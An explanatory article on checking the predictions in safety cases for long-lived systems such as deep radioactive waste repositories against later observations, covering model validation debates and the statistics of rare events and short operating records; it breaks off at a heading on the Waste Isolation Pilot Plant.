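# Checking the safety cases of long-lived engineered systems against what happened later

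## What a safety case predicts and what it means to check it later

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and period. Regulators ask for one before they license installations such as nuclear reactors and radioactive waste repositories, which last for decades or longer. Much of the evidence consists of predictions, such as how fast a metal will corrode, how often a pump will fail, or how much water will seep through rock. Retrospective validation means comparing the predictions made at design or licensing with what engineers and scientists later observed, to judge the safety case that relied on them.

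The safety case is a fairly new concept in waste disposal. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Safety Case for Deep Geological Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (2014) traces it to one of the agency's expert groups and a 1999 report. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then added it to its safety standards, and a 2011 European Union directive requires a decision process that follows the same pattern. A safety case also changes as the project advances. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Nature and Purpose of the Post-closure Safety Cases for Geological Repositories* (2013), an early case may rest on generic assumptions about the host rock, a case for a construction licence needs much firmer facts, and later updates include what the builders learn underground. Anyone checking the prediction years later may therefore find several versions of it.

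### A repository as the running example

In a deep repository, workers place the waste in tunnels roughly 250 to 1,000 metres below the surface, behind several barriers. *Geologic Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Waste*, by Birkholzer, Houseworth and Tsang, describes their purposes. The canister holds the waste and keeps groundwater away from it. It is made either of steel thick enough to take a long time to corrode through or of a corrosion-resistant metal such as copper. A buffer around the canister, usually of bentonite clay, supports the tunnel, blocks easy paths for water and slows any radioactive atoms that escape. The rock protects the canister and buffer from changes at the surface, lets little water through and binds some of the escaping atoms to its minerals. The canister, clay and tunnel seals are engineered barriers, which are man-made parts of a repository that keep waste in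 or water out. Finland's Onkalo repository follows this plan, and it will operate for a tiny fraction of the time its safety case covers.

The performance assessment, which much of the literature calls a safety assessment, is the calculation in the safety case that predicts how the repository will evolve and what it may release. In the usual workflow described by Birkholzer and colleagues, analysts select from long catalogues the features, events and processes that could matter at the site. They build and test a model of each component, often simplify it, and link the models into one model of the whole system. They then run that model many times with different scenarios and input values to calculate a radiation dose, or a health risk, for a representative person living nearby. Typical dose limits for the earlier periods are 0.1 to 0.3 millisieverts a year, compared with about 2.4 from natural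 background radiation.

Nobody will ever compare that final number with a measurement. National programmes require the calculation to cover periods from 10,000 to a million years, and in most designs the calculated dose peaks after several hundred thousand years. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency also says that the case for safety after closure should not depend on monitoring, since future societies may be unable or unwilling to monitor the site. Most checking therefore has to happen between the first excavation and the sealing of the tunnels, and it has to test the many smaller predictions used in the dose calculation.

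### Four types of prediction

Some of these smaller predictions describe the course of a physical process. Heat from the waste warms the clay and then fades, groundwater soaks into the clay and makes it swell, and copper corrodes. Each prediction is a curve with a band of uncertainty around it. Measurements contradict it if they fall outside the band or follow a different shape, as when a temperature peaks ten years early. The slowest processes matter most, but they are the hardest to check because they change so little during the observation period. Suppose a copper wall 50 millimetres thick has to last 100,000 years. It can lose at most half a thousandth of a millimetre a year on average, or 0.015 millimetres in thirty years of observation. An instrument must detect changes far smaller than that to tell an acceptable rate from an excessive one.

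Other predictions state the value of an input parameter, such as the hydraulic conductivity of the rock, which measures how easily water passes through it. Measurements from new boreholes or tunnels contradict the value if they fall outside the range the analysts used. In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) insist that the comparison be like with like. Hydrologists usually measure such properties over distances much smaller than the cells of their models, which are metres to kilometres across, and the relation between the two scales is uncertain. Drilling enough holes to resolve this uncertainty could change the rock's properties.

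A third group of predictions gives the frequency of an event. The analysts may have assumed that one canister in a thousand leaves the factory with a flaw that inspectors miss, or that an earthquake of a given size strikes once in so many thousand years. A single event rarely contradicts such a figure unless the predicted frequency was very low. The figure is in doubt when the number of events differs from the prediction by more than chance can easily explain. A few years without an event are weak evidence either way.

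The last type is the assumption that something can be ignored, and every assessment contains many of these. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Methods for Safety Assessment of Geological Disposal Facilities for Radioactive Waste* (2012) lists standard ways of handling an uncertainty, which include ruling out the event or process behind it and demonstrating that the uncertainty is irrelevant to safety. Regulators may also set a probability below which a developer need not consider a scenario. Microbial activity around the canister is one candidate for being ignored, but not all specialists accept leaving it out. At the agency's 2013 symposium, Pedersen and Hallbeck presented a poster entitled "Microbial processes need to be addressed in a competent safety case".

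One well-documented observation can overturn such an exclusion if the process turns out to be large enough to matter. But engineers install instruments where the safety case gives them a reason to, and they have no such reason to monitor a process it excludes. Evidence against the exclusion is therefore likely to be indirect, appearing as an odd reading in some other quantity. Of the four types, this is the hardest to test with a monitoring programme built strictly around the safety case.

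### How a check proceeds

Before there is anything to compare a prediction with, the operator records its value, uncertainty and date, and the edition of the safety case it belongs to. The currently approved assumptions and predictions form the baseline, and the operator compares new measurements with it. The operator also uses the baseline to choose monitoring parameters, which are quantities to measure regularly because the safety case contains an assumption or prediction about them. The operator can set a trigger value for each parameter in advance. A measurement beyond the trigger value requires investigation but does not by itself mean that the system is unsafe.

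Recording a prediction's uncertainty takes more care than recording its value. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency divides uncertainty into uncertainty about scenarios, about models, and about data and parameters. Analysts also often choose a deliberately pessimistic number when they lack a good one. If they assumed ten times the likely corrosion rate, a measured rate far below the assumption supports the argument for safety but doesn't show whether anyone understands the corrosion. Birkholzer and colleagues describe "risk dilution", a rare effect in which a cautiously wide range for an input lowers the calculated risk instead of raising it. A record of the prediction should therefore include whether it was a best estimate or a bound. Results from "what-if" scenarios don't belong in the comparison because they are not forecasts. In these scenarios, analysts assume implausible or physically impossible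 conditions, such as a barrier that vanishes, to see how robust the rest of the system is.

The next step is to measure the predicted quantity and compare the result with the prediction. The measurement also has an error band, because sensors drift and most readings depend on some theory of the instrument. A difference that the two bands together can cover does not contradict the prediction. Anything larger needs an explanation before the operator and the regulator can decide what to do. They may keep the baseline, correct an input and rerun the assessment, rebuild a model, or change how the facility operates. The most extreme response, which the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency includes, is to retrieve waste already in place if developments before closure show that the safety case did not properly account for important conditions.

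Different fields have different names for this work. A periodic safety review is a scheduled reassessment of a licensed facility, often every ten years, that considers operating experience. In hydrology, a post-audit compares a forecast with the outcome years later. A safety performance indicator is narrower and is monitored continuously. It is a metric with a threshold, used during operation to check whether one claim in a safety case still holds.

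### Four causes of a deviation

Suppose the performance assessment predicts that the clay beside a canister will be 70 to 80 degrees after ten years, but the sensor there reads 90. If the sensor works, the reading could have four kinds of cause.

| Cause | What it would be here | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | The rock conducts heat less well than the value in the model | Rock sensors read high too; new tests on rock samples give a lower conductivity |
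| Wrong model | The equations give the rock equal conductivity in every direction, but its layers carry heat better along than across | Readings come out too high in some directions and too low in others |
| Missing process | The clay next to the canister dries out and conducts heat poorly, and the model contains no drying | Clay sensors read high, rock sensors agree with the prediction, moisture falls |
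| System not built or run as described | The crew loaded hotter fuel, or set the canisters closer together than the drawings show | Loading records and a survey of the tunnel |

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If an input was wrong, analysts can correct it and rerun the model, which may change the predicted dose very little. A wrong model casts doubt on everything else that analysts calculated with it, including results for the distant future. A missing process is arguably the most serious, because the procedure for deciding what to leave out has failed once and may have failed elsewhere. A process counts as missing here if the analysts dismissed it or never thought of it, and as part of a wrong model if they described it badly, though the border between the two is blurred. If the builders departed from the plan, the model may still be sound, but the safety case describes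 a different facility from the one they built.

Earth scientists tend to concentrate on inputs and models. In a lecture on geotechnical engineering, Morgenstern, of the University of Alberta, adds human uncertainty to parameter and model uncertainty, and argues that a risk analysis that understates human involvement is almost naive. His cases include landslides and failed retaining works where the ground was only part of the cause.

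The cause of a mismatch can be hard to find, because hotter fuel and less conductive rock both raise the reading of a single sensor. Separating them takes a second sensor or the loading records. Oreskes and colleagues make the general point that an unfavourable comparison shows that something is wrong, but the modeller may not be able to find out what. A favourable comparison can also mislead, because errors can cancel. If the fuel were cooler than the records state and the rock conducted heat less well than assumed, the sensor could still read 75 degrees. The two errors might not keep cancelling as the fuel decays.

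### Why blind predictions count for more

A blind prediction is one that the modeller fixes before seeing the outcome. In 1973 the soil engineer T. William Lambe set out what became the standard classification of predictions, based on when the engineer makes them. Class A predictions come before the event, such as a prediction of an embankment's settlement made before it is built. Class B predictions come during the event and Class C predictions after it. In Morgenstern's table of the scheme, the engineer making a Class B or Class C prediction may or may not already know the results, so the class alone does not show whether a prediction was blind. A Class C calculation by someone who has not seen the measurements is still a fair test, although outsiders have to trust that the person did not look.

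A successful blind prediction is stronger evidence for a model than a match obtained by adjusting its inputs to fit the data. Suppose a sound model would put the measurement inside its predicted band nine times in ten, and an unsound one would do so by luck one time in ten. A blind success then multiplies the odds that the model is sound by nine. If the modeller instead adjusts the inputs until the curve passes through the data, an unsound model with enough adjustable inputs will match almost as reliably as a sound one. The multiplier then falls towards one, and the match is hardly any evidence that the model is sound. A very wide band has the same effect even when the prediction is blind, because the measurement would probably fall inside it whether or not the model was sound.

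Groundwater modellers know the water levels in wells far better than the properties of the rock, so they adjust the properties until the model reproduces the measured levels. They call this calibration. A common safeguard is to fit the model to one part of the record and test it on the rest. Oreskes and colleagues are sceptical of this because the second comparison almost always fails and modellers then adjust the inputs again, which makes the test part of the calibration. Andréassian's *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models* (2023) describes a stricter scheme by the hydrologist Vit Klemeš, with four levels of difficulty, from a separate period at the same site up to a neighbouring river basin under a contrasting climate. Klemeš later told Andréassian he had always expected that modellers with something to sell would avoid the tests, because they knew their models would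 not pass.

Measurements made after a prediction are a good test of it because nobody could have fitted the model to them. *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model* takes an Arizona model calibrated on records from 1923 to 1964 and compares its predictions for the following ten years with what happened. Predictions in a safety case are almost by definition Class A, made before the events they describe, and this is their main appeal as evidence. They stay Class A only if the original numbers are kept. Once an operator has updated the baseline with measurements from the tunnels, later agreement with the new baseline is partly agreement with data already used. A careful check compares each measurement with the last version of the baseline fixed before that measurement was taken.

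Morgenstern shows a scale for grading Class A predictions, which he applies to competitions in which up to 31 engineers forecast the behaviour of the same embankment or foundation. A prediction within 5 per cent of the actual value is excellent, within 15 good and within 25 fair, while an error of 25 to 50 per cent is poor. Barends, in *General Report of Technical Session 3B*, suspects that most geotechnical authors would be content with "first class predictions" that land within 50 per cent. Given errors of this size, a safety case that predicts the behaviour of soil or rock within a very narrow band deserves some suspicion, though a prediction with a realistically wide band will be hard to contradict.

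### The dispute over validation

Hydrologists have argued for more than thirty years over whether anyone can validate such models. Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992), in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, held that a groundwater model embodies hypotheses, which scientists can test and invalidate but never prove. They used an aquifer in South Dakota, a valley in California and bedded salt in New Mexico to show that calibration has no unique solution, because different sets of inputs fit the same data. In *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* (1993), the US Geological Survey told its staff to adopt their vocabulary and replace "validation" with terms such as "model evaluation" and "history matching", but conceded that the new wording does not change how much confidence a model deserves. Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993), in *Ground-water models*, were more worried about the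 public, who hear "valid" as "correct" whatever caveats the modeller attaches.

Oreskes and colleagues made the objection in philosophical terms. They argue that checking a statement's consequences can prove it only in a closed system, where nothing outside the statement can affect the result. Models of natural systems are never closed, because their inputs are incompletely known, their equations average over fine structure, and even the data rest on inference. Concluding that a model is true because its prediction matched the observation is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. If a model correctly predicts that the water in a well will stand at 12 metres, a different model could still have given the same level. A good fit to the past also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, because errors too small to notice over decades can grow over longer spans, and the system itself may change.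 They cite a review of five post-audits in which none of the models had predicted the future accurately.

"Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" (1994) argues that models of natural systems cannot be validated, in a strong sense of the word. In 1986 the US Department of Energy defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world", and a 1982 IAEA glossary gave a similar definition. The argument against validation in this sense is hard to answer, but it still allows for what the paper calls confirmation. Successful predictions make a model more probable, especially if they are numerous and varied, and confirmation is always a matter of degree.

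The best-known reply, which Andréassian reconstructs, came in 1992 from Ghislain de Marsily and two colleagues. They argued that nobody seriously expects to refute the conservation of mass or Darcy's law, the empirical rule that relates the flow of water through the ground to the pressure driving it. The parameters and the geometry remain uncertain, so they thought it worth running the model forward and comparing its predictions with data it had not been fitted to. Success would increase confidence in the model without making it certain. Konikow and Bredehoeft answered that the word "validation" was still misleading but agreed that post-audits were useful. The two sides disagreed less about checking predictions later than their titles suggest.

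Others resolved part of the dispute by tying validation to a purpose. Rykiel (1996), surveying ecological modelling, found that some authors called validation essential, some called it impossible and some allowed only invalidation. He proposed, as Andréassian quotes him, that a validated model is "acceptable for its intended use because it meets specified performance requirements". Sornette, Davis and colleagues (2007) start from the common definition of validation, in which a model's accuracy is also judged from the perspective of its intended uses. On this view, a check can refute a model for a purpose, by showing errors larger than the purpose allows, or support it for that purpose only.

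Oreskes and colleagues had already pointed out that if "adequate" means adequate for showing compliance with a regulation, somebody still has to ask whether the regulation is adequate, and who decides what counts as acceptable. They also noted that one group working on repository models had defined the first step of validation as developing a strategy for demonstrating compliance, which presupposes that the repository complies. Part of the remedy is to set the limits of acceptable error before the data arrive. The hydrologist Keith Beven goes further and asks on what basis a model should survive an attempt to reject it.

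The appeal to purpose is also stronger for some systems than for others. A dam model is meant to predict seepage and movement over the same decades in which engineers measure them, so a good record is direct evidence that the model suits its purpose. A repository model has to predict over a period thousands of times longer than any record, so it also matters whether the model has the mechanism right. Andréassian separates predictive from explanatory power. A model can predict well and still be wrong about the mechanism, as Ptolemy's astronomy was. Thirty years of agreement between predicted and measured temperature and water pressure support the modelling of heat and water under the conditions of those years. Using that agreement to support the predicted dose in the year 100,000 requires further arguments about chemistry, geology and climate. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency accepts that assessment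 models cannot be completely compared with measurements over such long periods. It reports that the difficulty of validating whole-system models was one reason the field moved from a single calculation to a safety case with several lines of reasoning.

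## How much a short operating record can show

Suppose a safety case predicts that a serious fire will break out underground at most once in 10,000 years. If the facility then runs for 25 years without such a fire, the record is consistent with the prediction, but also with far higher rates.

### The limit that a clean record sets

If events occur independently at a constant average rate of λ a year, the probability of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). Statisticians usually set the upper limit on λ at the rate where this probability is 5 per cent, because any higher rate would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty. Solving e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/T, or roughly 3/T. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the same rule to surgeons who have not yet met a particular complication. After n operations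 without it, the upper limit on its probability is 3/n, if n is more than 30.

For 25 years without a fire, the limit is 0.12 a year, or about one fire every eight years. The claimed rate was 0.0001 a year, so the limit is 1,200 times the claim. Lowering the limit to the claimed rate would take 3/0.0001 = 30,000 facility-years without a fire. The limit is the highest rate still compatible with the record. It is not an estimate of the true rate, and the record gives no evidence that the true rate is anywhere near 0.12.

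### Why one event counts for more than 25 clean years

| True yearly rate | Chance of 25 clean years | Chance of at least one event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (the claim) | 99.75% | 0.25% |
| 0.001 | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.01 | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| 0.12 (the upper limit) | 5.0% | 95.0% |

Suppose a safety case claims that a facility has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an event each year. If the facility were actually a hundred times more dangerous, it would still have a more than three in four chance of getting through 25 years without an event. An event in that period would be strong evidence against the claim, because its probability would be only 0.0025 if the claim were true.

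Twenty-five years without an event multiply the odds in favour of the claimed rate over a rival rate of 0.01 a year by 0.9975/0.779, or about 1.3. One or more events in that time multiply the odds against the claimed rate by 0.221/0.0025, or about 89. It would then take some 450 further years without an event to restore the original odds. The effects differ so much because 25 years without an event are likely at either rate, while an event is far more likely at the rival rate.

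The figure of 0.0025 applies only to a facility chosen before the event. Four hundred facilities with the same claim would accumulate 10,000 facility-years in 25 years, and we should expect one event among them if the claim is correct. An investigator who looks up a facility's safety case because it had an accident will find a number that seems damning but is very weak evidence against the claim. Widening the definition of the event after it has happened is misleading in a similar way.

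Even when an operating record fairly contradicts a claimed event rate, the true rate remains very uncertain. After one event in 25 years, the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.001 to 0.22 a year. The lower end is ten times the claimed rate of about 0.0001 a year, so the claim is seriously doubtful, but an analyst who has to replace it is left with a range whose upper end is more than 200 times its lower end.

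### Why testing cannot establish very low rates

This problem became acute for software engineers when aircraft and power stations began to depend on computers. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they say that such requirements directly prompted the 1993 paper. A requirement this strict is defensible because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

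An observer who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate, and then sees the system run for some period without failing, should give it a 50% chance of running for the same period again without failing. To reach a median time to failure of a billion hours, the observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

Other sources of evidence help less than one would hope. Suppose a development method has produced ten products and all of them met their reliability targets. An observer with no prior view of the method should expect the next product to succeed with probability (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that it misses its target. Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures are found early. In one command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose only from 289 to 1,054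 units while total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364. Littlewood and Strigini accept that good practice might achieve ultra-high reliability, but they think nobody would know until the product had been in use for a very long time.

Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center reach the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission implies a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. Testers running one copy of the system would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

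They find an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can try each in a tenth of a second, the expected test takes 16 days. Such accelerated testing is little use for flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second, but it is more promising for equipment that rarely has to act, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system. Under British nuclear guidance of the early 1990s, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, assessors were never to assume that such software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of 3/n, 30,000 simulated demands without a failure would support that figure if they resemble real ones. Testers cannot speed up a river's floods or a repository's groundwater in the same way.

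### Adding a record to what engineers already know

Assessors usually know something about a system already from test results, calculations and experience with earlier plants. Bayesian statistics combines this knowledge with the operating record. The assessor begins with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, then gives more weight to rates that made the observed record likely and less to the others. The resulting distribution is called the posterior.

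The usual prior for an event rate is a gamma distribution with parameters a and b. It roughly describes the beliefs of someone who has already seen a events in b years, and its mean is a/b. After x more events in T more years, the posterior is a gamma distribution with parameters a + x and b + T. Course slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission give a real prior for the rate at which a nuclear plant loses its outside power supply, with a = 1.58 and b = 43.96 years of reactor operation. Its mean is 0.036 a year. The plant in the example lost power once in 9.2 years, so the posterior has parameters 2.58 and 53.16 and a mean of 0.049 a year. The plant's record alone would give a rate of 0.109 a year. The prior moves the estimate about four-fifths of the way from that rate to the prior mean, which is sensible when the plant has contributed only one event.

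The method is sensitive to the choice of prior when events are so rare that no data support one. Consider two priors for the underground fire, both with the claimed mean of 0.0001 a year. One has a = 1 and b = 10,000, and the other has a = 0.01 and b = 100. Twenty-five years without a fire lower the first mean by a quarter of one per cent and the second by a fifth. One fire in those 25 years doubles the first mean to 0.0002 but raises the second to 0.008, about 81 times the claim. Few experts could say which prior expresses their opinion, yet the choice determines whether a fire requires a minor correction to the safety case or seriously undermines it.

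A strong prior can also largely determine the conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini ask what an observer must believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that the median time to failure is a million hours. In their most favourable example, the observer already gives the system a 46 per cent chance of lasting a million hours, so the test adds almost nothing.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions when no event has occurred. With a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, 25 years without an event give a mean rate of 0.04 a year, and the 95 per cent limit agrees with the 3/T rule. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives a mean of 0.02. A third prior, which weights each rate in inverse proportion to its size, gives no usable answer.

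### Conservative Bayesian inference

One response is to ask assessors to state only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 90 per cent confidence that the yearly probability of a fire is no more than 0.0001. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) takes this approach, which became known as conservative Bayesian inference, starting from the premise that an expert can rarely assert a claim about safety with certainty. Many priors fit the assessor's stated beliefs, so the analyst searches all of them for the one that gives the worst answer to the question at hand, and reports that answer.

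Strigini (2025), in slides for a June workshop, shows how much risk the unstated 10 per cent can add. Suppose that 90 per cent of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most one in ten million per flight, but the other 10 per cent have a probability of one in a hundred. A passenger who knows nothing else about a new model then faces an accident risk of about one in a thousand per flight, almost all of it from the 10 per cent. Such doubt is reasonable, because assessments made before operation can fail badly. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt on Arguments for High Dependability*, give the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples.

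The same reasoning applies to the underground fire. Treat each year as one trial. Before operation starts, the worst prior puts 90 per cent of its weight on a yearly probability of 0.0001 and 10 per cent on a fire being certain, so the chance of a fire in the first year could be as high as 0.1. After 25 clean years a certain fire is out of the question. The most damaging place for the 10 per cent is now a probability high enough to matter next year but low enough to have escaped notice so far, which turns out to be about 0.04. A facility with that yearly probability has a 36 per cent chance of 25 clean years. The chance of a fire next year is therefore at most

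(0.9 × 0.9975 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.36 × 0.04) / (0.9 × 0.9975 + 0.1 × 0.36) ≈ 0.0016.

If the assessor starts with 90 per cent confidence in the claim, the figure after 25 years without failure is about 1 in 600. This is 16 times the claim but some sixty times better than before operation, so the clean record is substantial evidence against a gross error. If the assessor could justify 99 per cent confidence at the start, the figure would be about 1 in 4,100. Cutting the initial doubt to a tenth therefore improves the result here roughly as much as a record ten times longer would. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, similarly find that prior knowledge helps substantially in assessing autonomous vehicles if the design justifies strong expectations of safety before road testing.

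Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show that a single failure can reduce the guaranteed probability of future success to zero, however many successes came before. This happens if the assessor has stated only one belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below some bound. The worst prior consistent with that belief puts the 90 per cent on a failure probability of exactly zero. The failure rules this out, leaving only the pessimistic 10 per cent. Salako and Muhammad reject the complaint that this is too conservative, because the assessor never supplied evidence to exclude that prior. To get a useful answer, the assessor also has to justify a limit on how bad the system is likely to be if the main claim is false.

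In the paper's calculations, an assessor who starts with all failure probabilities equally likely needs 4,602 demands without a failure to be 99 per cent sure that software will handle the next 46. If the assessor instead states only three partial beliefs that fit the same prior, one conservative calculation gives a requirement of 46,861. If one failure occurs, the required totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320, assuming that repairing the fault has not improved the software. The paper cites earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that keeping the failure in the record is more conservative than repairing the fault and restarting the count from zero.

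A conservative prior doesn't protect against a wrong model of how failures occur. The calculations above treat years or demands as independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) analyse a nuclear plant's protection system and conclude that this assumption can make an assessment extremely optimistic. If successes tend to follow successes, a system can be very likely to pass a long test even though its probability of failure is unacceptably high. Their method includes the assessor's doubt about independence in the calculation.

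*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that candid estimates are better than deliberately pessimistic ones, because cautious values may backfire in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several upper limits from the 3/n rule gives a more pessimistic result than the 5 per cent level suggests. Both objections matter when someone has to choose between two designs, since the one with the shorter record may look worse for that reason alone. They matter less when the question is whether a safety case would survive an error in its main assumptions. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) use the calculation to decide how fast to expand the operation of a new type of system. Operation starts on a small scale, which limits the risk, and each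 period without mishap supports a larger one. This approach suits a fleet of vehicles, which can grow gradually, better than a single dam.

### Slow drift

Counting events leaves out most of what instruments measure. A pressure sensor in the clay around a canister produces useful data every year even if nothing goes wrong, and an analyst can look for a trend. For example, 25 yearly readings might each have a random error of 10 kilopascals (kPa), about a tenth of atmospheric pressure. If the analyst fits a straight line to the readings, the standard error of its slope is the error of one reading divided by the square root of a sum. The sum adds up the squared distance, in years, of each reading from the middle of the record. Here it is 1,300, so the standard error is 10/√1,300, or about 0.28 kPa a year.

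The readings are precise enough to detect a substantial change. A trend of 1 kPa a year would be more than three and a half standard errors from zero, and the analyst would have about an 80% chance of detecting a trend of 0.8 kPa a year. The average pressure over the period is known even more precisely, with a standard error of 2 kPa. If the safety case predicted a stable pressure, or a rise of 2 kPa a year, the readings could clearly show that the prediction was wrong.

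Over 10,000 years, an uncertainty of 0.28 kPa a year grows to 2,800 kPa, and the 95 per cent range extends roughly twice that far in either direction. The water pressure 500 metres underground is only about 4,900 kPa, so a flat line through 25 years of data does not rule out a change as large as that entire pressure. A real trend of 0.1 kPa a year would almost certainly go undetected in 25 years, yet it would add 1,000 kPa over 10,000 years. Detecting it with the same reliability would take nearly a century of yearly readings.

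Reading the sensor more often helps only if the errors are independent. If the sensor's zero point drifts by 0.3 kPa a year, its readings show the same trend as a real change of that size in the clay, however many readings are taken. A second type of instrument or a fresh calibration can distinguish drift from a real change. Fitting a straight line also assumes a constant rate, but swelling clay may settle at a stable pressure and corrosion may speed up.

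The limits above all assume a constant event rate, but rates can also change over time. A clean record from a facility's first 25 years does not rule out failures from wear that begins in its sixtieth year. Butler and Finelli note that a system whose failure probability changes over time would need even more testing than one with a constant probability, because testers would have to estimate the rate separately for each period of interest.

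### Pooling similar facilities

Combining facilities gives a longer record. Ten facilities that have each run for 25 years without a fire provide 250 facility-years, which lowers the simple upper limit on the fire rate from 0.12 to 0.012 a year. In the conservative calculation with 90 per cent initial confidence, the worst-case chance of a fire next year falls from about 1 in 600 to 1 in 3,900. Both results assume that the facilities have the same underlying fire rate and that fires at different facilities are independent. They also assume that operators report every fire, since one concealed fire would invalidate both results.

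A pooled average can hide a bad facility. If 99 facilities each have an event rate of 0.00001 a year and one has a rate of 0.01, the average is 0.00011. That is close to the claimed 1 in 10,000, but the worst facility's rate is a hundred times the claim. There is about a 76 per cent chance that the group will have no events in 25 years. With no events, an analyst would calculate an upper limit of 0.0012 a year, which is correct for the average but far too low for the worst facility.

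Littlewood and Strigini separate two sources of error in predicting a new system's performance from the records of earlier ones. One is the limited sample, and this error shrinks as the record grows. The other is the possibility that the new system does not belong to the same population as the old ones, which more data from the old systems cannot reduce. Engineers have no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Dams and repositories share recognisable physical mechanisms, but the rock differs from site to site, and a repository programme does not have dozens of identical predecessors with a long record to draw on. The same problem arises within a single facility's record, because a new pump, a different waste package or a change of contractor can make the early years a poor guide to the later ones.

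A less demanding assumption is that facilities have different event rates drawn from one population. Analysts estimate how widely the rates vary, use that spread as the prior, and update it with each facility's record. The estimate for a facility with little data stays close to the population average, while the estimate for one with several events moves away from it. The approach fails for a facility unlike any in the population.

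Pooling canisters may make more sense inside a repository. If inspectors examine 3,000 canisters and find no serious flaw, the upper limit on the proportion with a detectable serious flaw is one in a thousand. That calculation assumes that each canister is a separate trial, which is doubtful if one machine welded all the lids.

### Precursors and common causes

Analysts can also estimate the rate of a rare accident by multiplying the rate of a precursor, a more common event that can lead to the accident, by the fraction of precursors that do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission slides give prior means of 0.036 a year for loss of outside power and about 0.005 per attempt for standby equipment failing to start. Multiplying these gives a rate of about 0.00018 a year, or once in 5,600 years, for losing power and then having one standby machine fail to start. No single plant will run long enough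 to check that rate directly, but operators across an industry can check both of its components.

The multiplication is valid only if every route to the accident includes the precursor and the second probability still holds under the conditions that caused the precursor. Tests of standby generators in dry weather may not show how likely they are to work when a flood has brought down the power lines and reached the generators.

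Precursor data also need careful recording. *CUBICS* (2026), on safety-relevant machine-learning components, includes near misses, tests and field data among the evidence that can support confidence in a safety claim. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds that logs that don't distinguish between types of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. Its example is a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. A detailed log of 50,000 decisions contains two needless interventions and two missed hazards, while a coarser log would contain four failures of unknown type.

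An operating record does not show what would have happened without an intervention. If a car brakes and nobody is hurt, analysts have to use a model to estimate whether braking was necessary. Similarly, if an operator shuts down a plant after an odd reading, whether the event counts as an accident precursor depends on someone's judgement of how it would have ended without the shutdown.

Shared causes of failure are the main source of error in calculations that multiply probabilities. Suppose a plant has two standby machines and each fails to start once in 200 attempts. If the failures are independent, both machines fail together once in 40,000 attempts. If just 5 per cent of each machine's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as bad fuel or the same maintenance mistake, they fail together about once in 3,700 attempts. A record of a few hundred attempts would probably contain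 no double failure in either case.

Butler and Finelli prove that, in computer systems that run three versions of a program and take a vote, measuring how often any two versions fail together is as hard as measuring the failure rate of the whole system. This is because the probability of two versions failing together cannot, by definition, exceed the failure probability of the system. In one of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so if failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. The true rate might be a thousand times higher, and a hundred years of testing would still most likely show no simultaneous failures.

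Experiments have shown that the assumption of independence can be false. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran each on a million inputs, and simultaneous failures were much more common than independence would allow. Those programs were unreliable enough for failures to appear. For highly reliable programs, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments could disprove independence but never confirm it. Engineers defending a claim of independence therefore have to argue from the design, for instance by pointing out that the two machines have separate fuel tanks, separate rooms and different maintenance crews.

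## Routine monitoring at an operating repository: the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

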